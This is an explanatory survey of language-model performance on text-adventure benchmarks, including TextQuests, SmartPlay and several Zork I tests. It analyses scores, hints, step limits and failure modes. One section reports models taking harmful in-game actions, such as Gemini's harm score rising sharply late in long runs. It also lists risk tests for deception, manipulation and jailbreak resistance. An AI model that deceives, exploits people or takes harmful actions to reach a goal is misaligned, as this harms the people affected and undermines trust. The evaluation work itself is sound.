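The generated games also give the player clearer instructions. The player gets a recipe in a cooking game and a description of what to accomplish in ScienceWorld. In a Jericho game, the prompt gives only the goal of finishing with the highest score, and the model may have to discover what earns points. In Lee's runs of Zork, for example, GPT-4 Turbo never learned that treasures belong in the trophy case.

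Error messages affect performance even in very short games. ALFWorld has the shortest solutions of the five environments, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all did worse there than in the other generated games. The game returns "Nothing happens" for every failed command, whether the player misspelled a word or tried something impossible. This led to the most common failure, in which a model picked up an object loosely related to the task, then tried to pick up the one it needed and did not infer that it had to put the first one down.

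ScienceWorld returns error messages that explain what went wrong, but models sometimes ignored them. A model would get the wording of a pick-up command wrong, fail to get the object, and leave the room without trying again. Weaker models fell into loops, and some kept restarting the game.

The number of possible commands also grows from one environment to the next. Typing "help" brings up 13 command patterns in ALFWorld and 26 in ScienceWorld, while a typical Jericho game has about 200. None of the TALES environments gave the models a list of the commands that would work at a given moment, so such lists can't explain the gap between the environments. The lists matter when comparing TALES with tests that supply them.

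Jericho games are longer, vaguer and less predictable all at once, so TALES can't show how much each difference contributes. Two smaller studies of household tasks show the effects of some of these differences more clearly.

### Putting things away, with and without hints

Zhuo and Murata (2024), in *Utilizing GPT-4 to Solve TextWorld Commonsense Games Efficiently*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on games in which the player tidies up by putting each misplaced object where it belongs, such as a dirty shirt in the washing machine. The games range in difficulty from one object in one room to seven objects in two rooms. GPT-4 chose from a list of available commands and could make up to 20 moves. People need about 15 on average to finish a hard game.

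The game announces a point when the player puts an object in the right place, but doesn't indicate when a place is wrong. Zhuo and Murata's harness added a message after a misplaced object, telling GPT-4 that the position was wrong and that it should try somewhere else, "maybe the other room". They also gave GPT-4 an example of a completed game and asked it to reason before choosing. The scores are shares of the available points, averaged over five games at each level.

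| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, full prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no added feedback | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no example | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, full prompt | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Best trained program | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Without the added feedback, GPT-4 scored below the best program trained on such games, although that program had 50 moves per game. The hint helped by pointing out the mistake and suggesting where to look next. Zhuo and Murata ran each game only once, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. A gap of 0.06 over five games is about two objects.

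Most of GPT-4's errors involved things that belonged in the other room. On a patio with a carton of milk, it reasoned that the table was the best place available. After the harness marked this as wrong, GPT-4 inferred that there might be a refrigerator indoors, walked into the kitchen and found one. In another game it put clean socks into a shoe cabinet, was told that this was wrong, took them out and put them straight back, saying that the earlier message might have been about a different item. It also needlessly closed a wardrobe, which removed it from the list of places to put clothes.

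### Delivering three objects without a list of commands

Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*, built a similar household but made the models write their own commands. The player had 50 turns to bring three objects to their proper places and then type "done". In easy episodes, the objects were in plain view and close to their destinations. In hard ones, they were inside closed containers and farther from their destinations. Some episodes let the player carry only two objects at once, and some asked for a plan along with each command.

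Each model played 128 episodes. In the table, an episode is "lost" if the model declared itself done too early and "aborted" if the model ran out of turns or broke the required format.

| Model | Solved | Lost | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.4% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.1% | 41.4% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o put 72 percent of the objects in the right place, which means it partly completed many of the episodes it failed. It had particular trouble with hidden objects. When it did not have to write plans and had no limit on how much it could carry, it solved 11 of 16 easy episodes and 7 of 16 hard ones. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini solved 13 of 16 at each level.

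All the models made errors in navigation. Claude tried to walk from the bedroom straight to the hallway, although the hallway wasn't among the exits the game had listed. It then learned the rule and followed it for the rest of the episode. Weaker models repeated the mistake many times. Models also tended to stop exploring once they had found something close enough to what the task required. When asked to put objects on a table, most used a side table and never saw the real table in another room.

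Sometimes a model's own reasoning led it into an error. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, put a book on a kitchen counter even though it had already found the shelf where the book belonged. It then wrote that "on the shelf" could mean any high place.

Asking the models for a plan often made them do worse. In hard episodes without a carrying limit, o3-mini's successes fell from 13 to 8 out of 16. Early in an episode, the models hadn't yet explored the house, so they wrote steps such as "find apple and table", which the parser couldn't execute. After enough exploration, o3-mini once wrote nine correct moves in advance, including the trips it needed to stay within the carrying limit.

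Some failures have little to do with households. The most common cause of aborted episodes for Claude and o3-mini was a missing ">", which had to come before each command. Jordan and colleagues did not test human players, but they say they are sure people would find the task trivial. That is plausible, though people would make typing errors too.

### SmartPlay and its human baseline

In *SmartPlay*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to separate the abilities that such tasks combine. They named nine: understanding long text, reasoning, following rules, planning, generalization, judging odds, learning from interaction, recovering from mistakes and spatial reasoning. They chose six games that require these abilities to different degrees and compared two 2023 versions of GPT-4 with human players.

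| Game | Task | Main demands | GPT-4, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Find the better of two slot machines in 50 rounds | Judging odds | 97–100% |
| Rock Paper Scissors | Exploit an opponent's habits | Odds, rules, learning | 91–98% |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move three disks between rods | Planning, reasoning | 83–90% |
| Messenger | Deliver a message and avoid an enemy | Reading a difficult manual | 87–97% |
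| Crafter | Survive, gather materials and make tools | Almost all nine | 26–32% |
| Minecraft | Find a landscape such as a forest | Space in three dimensions | 59–61% |

The percentages put the lowest possible score at 0 and the human average at 100:

relative score = (model − minimum) / (human − minimum)

In the easier version of Messenger, for example, the minimum score is −1, people scored 1 and the newer GPT-4 scored 0.8. That gives 1.8 / 2, or 90 percent.

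Crafter and Minecraft are normally played on a screen, and they are text games only because a program describes the scene in lines such as "water 5 steps to your south-west". Messenger is a borderline case, which Wu and colleagues call a text game because the player must understand a written manual, but a program also describes its grid of objects. The other three games need no picture, but they have no written world to explore either. In all six, the model picks from a list of actions.

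The human baseline came from three players who knew the games very well, including some of the researchers. Each played Crafter once. Newcomers would presumably have done worse, so the gap is between GPT-4 and experts.

GPT-4 also had much less information to work with, since it could see only its last five steps in Crafter and its last two in Minecraft. Models in Minecraft often went north for a while and then south again. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of poor spatial reasoning, but a player who remembers only two steps could easily do the same. The Minecraft task also failed to separate strong models from weak ones, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 matched GPT-4's score of 61 percent.

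The games don't isolate the abilities very well either. Wu and colleagues scored each ability by averaging the game scores, giving more weight to games that require more of that ability. Crafter has the greatest weight for learning from interaction, so GPT-4's poor result there lowers that score, whatever the cause. But GPT-4 did about as well as the experts in the slot machine game, which also requires learning from results.

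Most models could recite the widely published solution to the Tower of Hanoi from the starting position, but got confused after a few moves. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the positions in the middle are rare in training data. Claude's trouble with Zork fits the same pattern, since it knew about the game but still went off course once it began playing.

### When a model judges whether a game can be won

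Since models do well in small generated worlds, researchers might want to use them to check whether a new game works. *BYTESIZED32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 96 small text games that GPT-4 had written as code. A GPT-4 agent and a person each played the games to find out which could be won. The agent found only about half as many winnable games as the person did, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43.

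Kappa corrects for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a person judges 40 of 100 games winnable and a model judges 20 winnable, including 17 of the person's 40. They agree on those 17 games and on 57 that both judge unwinnable, or 74 percent of the total. Two judges who said "winnable" at random, but at those same rates, would agree on 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.41, so 74 percent agreement can give a kappa close to the one in the study.

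GPT-4 was a much better judge when it did not have to finish a game. Its kappa with human raters was 0.89 on whether a short stretch of play was physically realistic, such as needing to open a fridge before taking something out. Only one person checked whether the games could be won, and that person could also have missed a solution, though Wang and colleagues report that most games were obviously winnable or obviously not. They used that person's verdicts for their results, in which 37.5 percent of the games were winnable after GPT-4 had a chance to fix its code. Using the GPT-4 agent's verdicts instead would have excluded many working games.

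## TextQuests, a test on 25 commercial adventures

TALES limited models to 100 steps, so it didn't show how far they would get with more time and help. In TextQuests, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, gave models 500 steps per game and let them undo mistakes. They also gave the models the publisher's hint booklets in half of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, finished none of the 25 games without the hints and five with them.

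Infocom sold all of these games in the 1980s. They include the three *Zork* games, detective stories such as *Deadline* and *The Witness*, science fiction such as *Planetfall*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

### The rules of the test

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic and Google had shown their models playing Pokémon, a console game with graphics. Harnesses for such demonstrations often summarize the history, find paths or provide a notepad. Phan and colleagues argue that this help makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed, so they allowed no outside tools. The model has only the text of the session, all of which stays available to it until the run ends.

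Claude Opus 4's longest history reached 140,000 tokens. Over the 12,500 steps of its runs without hints (25 games of 500 steps), it processed 524 million tokens, an average of about 42,000 per command. Caching keeps the cost manageable, because the provider can store its processing of earlier text and process only the newest lines in full. More than 99 percent of Claude's input came from the cache.

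Keeping tools out makes models easier to compare, but people don't play long adventures without them. The people who took the 2024 map test all needed notes.

The prompt includes the game's name, its maximum score and an instruction to finish the game. The test is not designed to prevent contamination, since the name makes it easier for a model to recall anything it has read about the game.

Infocom's game boxes included printed items that players called "feelies", and some puzzles depend on information in them. The harness includes their text in every run. Without it, a model could fail a puzzle only because it lacked information that every buyer had.

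The hint booklets, called InvisiClues, were a separate product. Each lists questions a stuck player might have, with answers in stages, from a nudge to something close to a solution. One question in the *Zork I* booklet is about the control panel at the dam. From its answers, the player learns that the bolt can turn, that turning it takes a wrench, and that the panel must first be active, which a green bubble indicates. The player can learn from another question, about the bubble, that buttons in the maintenance room control the panel. The player still has to find the wrench, reach the maintenance room, press the right button and return to the dam.

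Other hints keep players from wasting effort. In *Wishbringer*, a player who wants to get through a locked gate learns from successive answers that only the gravedigger has the key, that he is nowhere to be seen, and finally that the gate can't be unlocked and there is another way out. A person would normally read one answer at a time and stop once they had enough help, but the model gets the whole booklet at the start, including answers about places it hasn't reached.

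To undo a mistake, the model types "restore" and the number of an earlier step. This is more lenient than the original games, where a player has to save before things go wrong. The game returns to its earlier state, but the history keeps the abandoned attempt. If a model picks up a lamp at step 210 and then restores step 200, the lamp is back where it was, but the history still contains the message confirming that the model took it.

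### Counting checkpoints instead of points

Phan and colleagues decided against using the game score because Infocom's designers often gave points to encourage exploration or replay. They found that game progress, measured along an ideal solution, followed the advance through the story more closely than the score did.

If P_g is the highest percentage of checkpoints that the model reaches in game g, the overall score for N games is the plain average:

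average game progress = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

Here is an invented example with three games:

| Game | Checkpoints in the game | Most completed at any moment | Completed when the run ends | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 3 | 50% |
| C | 30 | 3 | 3 | 10% |

The average is (40 + 50 + 10) / 3, or 33.3 percent. In game B, the player completed five checkpoints, then restored an earlier step to try something else and never got back to where it had been, but it keeps the 50 percent. Experimenting from an old save therefore uses up steps but never lowers the score.

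Every game counts equally, however many checkpoints it has, so one more checkpoint would raise the average by 3.3 points in game B but only 1.1 points in game C. Pooling the checkpoints instead would give the player 16 of 60, or 26.7 percent.

The measure works best for a game with one main route. *The Witness* has as many as 30 possible endings, so it is harder to identify what every successful player must do. The model is given the maximum score and the goal of finishing, but not the checkpoints, so a model that pursues points may spend steps on actions that don't count as progress.

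### Results with and without hints

The table covers 12 of the 22 models that Phan and colleagues tested. The models that can reason at length before answering ran at a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain, in points | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 | 4 |
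| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.2 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 29.5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 18.9% | 41.9% | 23.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 26.2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 12.8% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.6% | 15.9% | 5.3 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 2.9 | 0 |

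No model finished any game without hints. Even so, GPT-5 got more than a third of the way on average.

With hints, GPT-5 usually got well past the middle of the games it failed to finish, but not close to the end. It averaged 70 percent progress across all 25 games. Since the five it finished count as 100 percent each, the other 20 average (25 × 70 − 5 × 100) / 20, or 62.5 percent.

Smaller models generally did much worse than larger ones from the same company. Without hints, GPT-5 mini made less than half as much progress as GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 mini made less than half as much as GPT-4.1. But Grok 3 mini beat Grok 3 without hints and fell behind only when both had the booklets.

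The researchers ran each model once in each condition. Averaging over 25 games reduces the effect of luck, but a difference of two or three points between models could easily disappear in a second run. The gap between scores with and without hints is far too large to disappear that way.

### What the hints separate

The hint booklets mostly help a player know what to do, but the player can still fail to carry it out. Even with the hints, GPT-5 missed 30 percent of the checkpoints. Many of those failures probably happened because it had trouble finding the right place, having the right object there, or keeping track of what it had already done.

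Some models' scores without hints were a poor guide to how well they could follow good advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini scored within a point of each other without hints, but with them Gemini reached 60.6 percent, GPT-4.1 reached 37.5 and Grok 3 mini reached 32.2. GPT-5 mini trailed GPT-4.1 by seven points without hints and led it by almost five with them.

Some models may gain much more than others because following a hint takes several steps. The model has to find the relevant question, match it to its situation and turn a vague sentence into commands that the parser accepts. The models that gained 25 points or more were, except for GPT-5 mini, the largest their makers offered or close to it. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, gained 1.1. Reasoning at length might help, since GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason that way, gained less than half as much as GPT-5, but o4-mini and DeepSeek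 R1 reason at length and gained only 7.8 and 8.6 points.

The comparison doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from execution. A booklet also names rooms and objects, which shows the player what there is to find and reduces exploring. Some answers are also so cryptic that a model could fail to interpret them. GPT-5's missing 30 percent therefore includes some puzzles whose answers it did not interpret correctly.

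The hints also provide evidence about contamination. A model that could recall and use the solutions from its training data would have gained little from the booklets. The best models gained about 30 points or more, so they clearly weren't playing from a complete memory of the solutions, though partial memories may still have helped.

### More steps, second chances and longer reasoning

The known solution to *Zork I* takes 400 steps, so a newcomer who wasted more than 100 commands could not finish within the 500-step limit. To see whether more steps would help, Phan and colleagues extended the test to 800 steps for five models.

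| Model | No hints, 500 steps | No hints, 800 steps | Hints, 500 steps | Hints, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 41.2% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 35.7% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 25.4% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 21.1% | 42.1% | 45.1% |

TextQuests calls the gains after step 500 minimal, which seems fair for the stronger models. Without hints, GPT-5 advanced by about 7.6 points per 100 steps during the first 500 steps and by 1.1 points per 100 after that. GPT-5 mini is a less clear case, because its progress without hints rose by 5.2 points after step 500, an increase of a third. Stopping at 500 steps therefore made it look somewhat worse than it was.

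Being able to restore earlier steps made a bigger difference. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each made over 10 points more progress after 500 steps, and Grok 3 mini about six points more. Models used old saves to try different approaches to the same puzzle. The better models gained more, perhaps because a second attempt helps only if the player works out what went wrong in the first.

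Being able to restore an old save matters especially in "cruel" games such as the three Zorks. Without it, a single bad command early in the game could cap a model's progress for the remaining steps, and the result would be a poor measure of how well it handles the later puzzles.

Longer reasoning raised scores only up to a point. The researchers compared each model's progress with the number of tokens it wrote per step. Models that wrote more generally got further, but the benefit shrank as the amounts grew. Their totals for the whole test give a sense of the differences:

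| Model | Tokens written, no hints | Average per step | Progress | Tokens written, hints | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 million | 800 | 30.9% | 9.6 million | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.1 million | 248 | 26.4% | 2.8 million | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 million | 216 | 23.2% | 2.2 million | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7 million | 56 | 22.8% | 0.7 million | 37.5% |

With hints, o3 wrote more than four times as much as Gemini and made the same progress. Without hints, GPT-4.1 made nearly as much progress as Gemini while writing about a quarter as much. The models come from different companies and divide text into tokens differently, so the table can't show how thinking for longer would affect a single model's progress.

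Much of a long adventure doesn't need deep thought. Walking back through five known rooms takes five commands, and a model gains nothing by reasoning at length about each one. Phan and colleagues suggest that an ideal player would vary its effort, thinking hard about puzzles and very little about routine movement.

### The matchbook, the cliff and the maze

In *Zork I*, models left a matchbook in the Atlantis Room and later wrote that they had dropped it in the Studio, even though the correct location was still in the history.

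When a player drops an object, Zork replies only "Dropped." and doesn't name the room. To work out where the object is, the model has to find the drop command and then trace back to the last place the player entered. This differs from the usual test of long memory, in which researchers hide one fact in a long document and ask the model to retrieve it. In a game, the document consists of the player's own moves, and a fact from step 100 may no longer hold at step 300.

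Restoring old saves may add to the confusion, because a history with several abandoned attempts can contain two or three accounts of where the same object went, and only one is true in the current game.

In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down. They only had to reverse the moves they had made on the way up, which were all in the history. If a climb went north, up and west, for example, the way down would be east, down and south. Phan and colleagues see this failure as a basic difficulty in building and using a mental map.

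That reading fits the earlier map tests, in which GPT-4 found only about half of the routes that needed a move missing from the walkthrough. But the questions in those tests specified the route to find, whereas on the cliff the model had to recognise for itself that it could reverse the moves of its climb. Some models might have done this correctly if asked, and the game transcripts can't show whether a model failed to recognise that it should reverse the moves or was unable to do so.

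Phan and colleagues also report that all the frontier models struggled in the maze in *Zork I*, where many rooms have nearly the same description. People traditionally solve it by dropping a different object in each room as a landmark. This works only if the player remembers where it dropped each object, and the matchbook error was a failure to remember this.

As the history grew, models more often went in loops or acted as if they were carrying things they had never picked up. They also became more likely to repeat earlier commands instead of making a new plan. Google's researchers had noticed the same tendency when Gemini played Pokémon.

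This could explain why the extra 300 steps helped so little, because a model that mostly repeats itself won't benefit from more turns. But the remaining puzzles may also have been the hardest, in which case progress would have slowed even with a perfect memory. Starting a model from a late saved game with only a short history would help tell the two explanations apart.

The researchers give examples of these failures without counting them, so it isn't clear how much each kind limited the models' progress. It would be especially useful to know how often a model failed when it had the right hint in its context but was wrong about what it was carrying.

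### How the harm score adds up

TextQuests also includes a harm score for a model's actions in the games. Phan and colleagues calculated it using labels from 2021, when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues labelled actions in the same 25 games by their moral significance to study whether game-playing programs could learn to behave well.

Each harmful action has a degree. The harm in a game, H_g, is the sum of the degrees of all the harmful actions the model takes, and the overall score is the average across games:

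average harm = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

If a model takes three harmful actions in one game, with degrees of 1, 1 and 3, its harm for that game is 5. If it scores 0 in a second game and 10 in a third, its average harm across the three games is 5.

The labels cover what philosophers call pro tanto harm, which is harm done by an action even if there are good reasons for it. Breaking a window to rescue someone from a fire would count. A model can therefore accumulate harm labels while doing what the story requires, and the only goal in the TextQuests prompt is to finish the game.

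Progress is measured at the player's best point, while harm is added up over the whole run. A longer run therefore gives a model more chances to do harm and no way to lower its total, as the 800-step runs clearly show. The last two columns divide the totals by the number of steps.

| Model, without hints | Harm after 500 steps | Harm after 800 steps | Per 100 steps, shorter run | Per 100 steps, longer run |
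|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 18.7 | 25.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 39.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.0 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

GPT-5's total score rose by half, but its score per step hardly changed. Comparing its 26.2 with another model's score after 500 steps would make GPT-5 look much worse than it is, so Phan and colleagues recommend dividing scores by the number of steps whenever runs differ in length. Even their standard runs differ slightly in length when the model has hints, because a run stops when the model finishes the game.

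Gemini's harm score more than doubled in the last 300 steps, while its progress rose by only 2.2 points. It may have turned to violence in many games once it got stuck, but a single game could also have produced most of the increase. If a model used all 300 extra steps of one game to repeat an action with a degree of 2, and every repetition counted, it would add 600 points to that game and 24 to the average over 25 games. Gemini's average harm score rose by 23.9, though nothing suggests that such a loop was the cause.

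A low harm score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is careful. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score without hints, 7.4, but it also made the least progress, and a player that barely leaves the starting area meets few characters it could hurt. Still, opportunity can't fully explain the differences in harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made only 11.7 percent progress but scored 22.8 for harm, well above GPT-5, which got more than three times as far. The most informative comparison is between Grok 4, which scored 30.4 for harm, and o3, which scored 18.7, because they made almost equal progress and so had about the same access to the later parts of the games.

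### MACHIAVELLI and the risk index

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a dashboard that ranks frontier models on their abilities and their risks. Its Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning safer models, and averages six tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Help with biology questions that could aid misuse |
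| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to prompts designed to get around safety training |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure |
| MACHIAVELLI | Deceiving and exploiting others in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Harmful actions in Infocom's games |

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, also consists of text games, but the player picks from a short list of choices instead of typing commands. The option to lie or betray someone may therefore be printed on the screen, whereas in TextQuests a model usually has to think of the harmful command itself and type it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave in difficult situations, includes MACHIAVELLI among the benchmarks that each target a specific kind of risk.

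The index is an average of six scores, and text games make up a third of it. A model that lowered its TextQuests Harm score by 12 points would lower its index by two. When the dashboard launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. A good result on one test can make up for a poor result on another, so these rankings don't show how either model behaved in the Infocom games.

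TextQuests Harm adds up the harm labeled in a model's actions, regardless of the model's intent. A model that attacks a monster because the game leaves no other way forward gets the same mark as one that attacks for no reason. The model's brief written reasoning might help distinguish the two cases, but the score doesn't use it. The Center for AI Safety describes the score as a measure of how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions, which overstates what it measures, since it neither accounts for intent nor estimates a probability.

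### The test in late 2026

In late 2025, TextQuests was one of five tests behind the dashboard's ranking of text abilities. The others covered coding, systems administration, expert reasoning and abstract reasoning. By October 2026, the Center had reduced the text tests to two, TextQuests and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions), raising TextQuests' share of the ranking from a fifth to half.

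In December 2026, Phan and colleagues' website still described the same test, with 25 games and no outside tools. But the models in their published results date from 2025, and far stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5's 37.8 percent reflects what models could do in the summer of 2025 and shouldn't be taken as the limit of what they can do now.

A model's average on the dashboard can't fill that gap, because an average of 60 on the two text tests could come from 50 on TextQuests and 70 on the exam, or from 75 and 45. Even a separate TextQuests figure needs a label showing whether the model had the hint booklets. GPT-5 reached 37.8 percent without them and 70 percent with them.

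## Zork I in 2025 and 2026, tested under three sets of rules

TextQuests averages its results over 25 games. Three other tests used only *Zork I*, and their results appear to conflict. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best scored about 75 of the 350 points. An older OpenAI model scored 222 in *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, a test on the website Affinelayer. *zork-bench* (Aiken, 2026) let models take notes and use maps, but most still collected no more than a couple of treasures.

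The tests differ in how much help they gave, when they stopped a run and how often they repeated it:

| | Gerrits | Affinelayer test | Aiken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | The game's name, or a summary of the manual | Manual, map and solution guide | No map, a map the model draws, or a full map |
| Step limit | 500 | 200, or 400 for stronger models | 500 |
| What ends a run early | Death, or "I give up" | Quitting, or the same command ten times in a row | Not stated |
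| Runs | Five per model and prompt | One per model | Not stated |
| Best result | About 75 points | 222 points (o3-pro) | A couple of treasures for most models |
| People tested | None | One, with the same help: 350 points | Newcomers, for an hour: about as far as most models |

### A manual that made no difference

Gerrits gave the models the full session history but instructed them to reply with only a command. The shorter of two prompts named the game as Zork but gave no other information about it. The longer one included a summary of the original manual, with a list of useful commands, warnings about the thief and the dark, and an explanation that treasures earn points in the trophy case.

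On average, the models got less than 10 percent of the points, which is fewer than the 35 a player has on first reaching the cellar. Aiken, looking at the same chart, puts the average at around 50. An average below 35 is not clearly better than the 28 points that GPT-4 Turbo averaged in 2024 with a record of its moves, although the rules were different. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and ChatGPT 5.2 did worst.

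The scores were about the same with either prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with extended thinking than without it. Gerrits treats both as findings, but five runs can reveal only large differences. Suppose a model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented figure. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard error of

25 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 15.8

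A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. That threshold is 32 points here, so the manual would have had to nearly double an average of 35 points to reach it. Gerrits acknowledges that five runs per setting can't establish that there was no difference.

The number of runs is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 40, but six model configurations with two prompts and five runs per prompt would make 60. Forty would fit four configurations. The paper also reports that thinking made little difference for ChatGPT and Gemini, but it lists ChatGPT only at two levels of thinking and Gemini only with thinking on. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model listed both with and without thinking.

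The manual didn't help, probably because much of it explains how to move, pick things up and fight, which these models could already do. The rule about the trophy case might have been new information, but a player who knows the rule still has to find a treasure and carry it to the case.

### Playing with the solution in hand

The Affinelayer test gave models far more information: the manual, a map and a guide on how to beat the game. Models that couldn't process images didn't get the map. Some models had probably been trained on such guides, and giving one to every model reduced their advantage over the others.

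One person played with the same material and scored all 350 points in 360 actions. They made two mistakes, trying to light a candle with an unlit match and asking for an "air pump" by a name the game didn't accept. This result shows that someone with the guide can finish the game, but not how well a newcomer would solve the puzzles.

The model that scored 222 was o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer. It took 348 actions and recovered from most of its mistakes. At the listed price per action, the run cost about $79, compared with $40 for the person.

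Most of the other models did much worse with the same guide. GPT-4o mini dropped its lantern just before going through the one-way trap door, then waited below for the rest of the run. A DeepSeek model reached the troll without a sword, attacked it with a lantern and quit after 32 actions. OpenAI's o1 found the painting but didn't take it up the nearby chimney to the house. Instead, it wandered underground picking up treasures until it had to drop some to take others.

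Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely but picked up the leaflet from the mailbox at the start. It was then carrying too much to climb the chimney, and it never recovered. When the tester added an instruction to drop the leaflet and tried several more runs, Gemini reached 98 points. No model scored higher until o3-pro, but the tester left the score out of the results because of the extra instruction and repeated runs.

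The guide therefore explains part of the gap between 75 and 222, but it didn't help every model equally. The rules on death also matter. Dying in Zork costs 10 points and the player can usually continue, but Gerrits ended the run when the player died. If Gerrits read the score after the death, the player also lost those 10 points, a large deduction when the average was below 35.

The page gives contradictory results for a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Its text describes the run as the best so far and stuck very near the end, but its table lists 15 points after 400 actions. Both can't be right, so the run doesn't show what newer models can do. The text's explanation for getting stuck there is still plausible. A player apparently needs the full score to receive the map that leads to the ending, so losing 10 points in a single death can make the ending unreachable.

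### Maps, notes and an hour of play by newcomers

Aiken's zork-bench can let a model take notes and draw a map as it explores, or give it a complete map at the start, which was a common way for people to play. Most models discovered fewer than half the rooms within 500 turns.

Maps did not help consistently. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, explored about equally well with no map, a map it drew itself or a full map. GLM, another Chinese model, did rather well without any tools. When the models drew their own maps, they all explored at a similar pace, but with the full map their results varied widely. Aiken suspects that the full map takes up too much of the context window.

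The result may also be partly due to the measure. Aiken plotted the number of rooms each model discovered, and a player with a map has less reason to visit new rooms. A player who walks straight to a treasure and carries it home might see only a dozen. Aiken would have to compare points or treasures as well to find out whether maps help.

For a human comparison, Aiken invited people at the Recurse Center to play for an hour through the same harness. People new to the game got no further than the models, and only a Claude Sonnet model did better than them, in a run that cost $50. Aiken does not say how many people took part or what they scored.

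The newcomers had only an hour, which allows 180 commands at 20 seconds each, about a third of the models' limit. If they kept roughly that pace, they matched most of the models in far fewer steps. They would presumably have improved with more time, whereas models in TextQuests advanced slowly after step 500. Even so, this is the only one of the three tests that measured newcomers, and it suggests that a low score in a first session of Zork is normal.

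### Typing "echo" in the loud room

One puzzle shows how a model can score points from memory. A platinum bar lies in a room so loud that the game repeats the player's words instead of acting on them. If the player tries to take the bar, the game replies "bar bar ...". Typing "echo" changes the acoustics and lets the player pick up the bar.

A player who doesn't know the answer has to work out that the game's replies are a clue. Some models instead typed "echo" as soon as they entered the room. Aiken takes this as a sign that they already knew the solution and did no reasoning. That is the most likely explanation, but they could also have guessed from the room's description, which mentions reverberating sound. The game awards the same points either way.

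To test whether a model is relying on memory or reading the descriptions, zork-bench can change the facts of the game. For example, the jeweled egg in a tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. A model that relies on memory should do worse in the altered game, while one that reads the descriptions should do about as well as before. Aiken said the results would come in a later post, so there are no findings yet.

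Any drop in performance could understate or overstate how much a model relied on memorization. If only names and places change, a model might recognize the puzzle and still use a remembered solution. A model could also do worse without having memorized anything if the changes make the game less sensible. Having newcomers play both versions would show how much harder the altered game is.

### Why published solutions weren't enough

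Complete solutions to Zork have been online for decades, and Aiken finds it strange that models trained on so much of the internet can't simply use them. A reader commenting on *Agentic AI gets lost*, an essay about another Zork test, suggests that the solutions may be drowned out by everything else a model has learned, or that models may have trouble turning what they know into actions.

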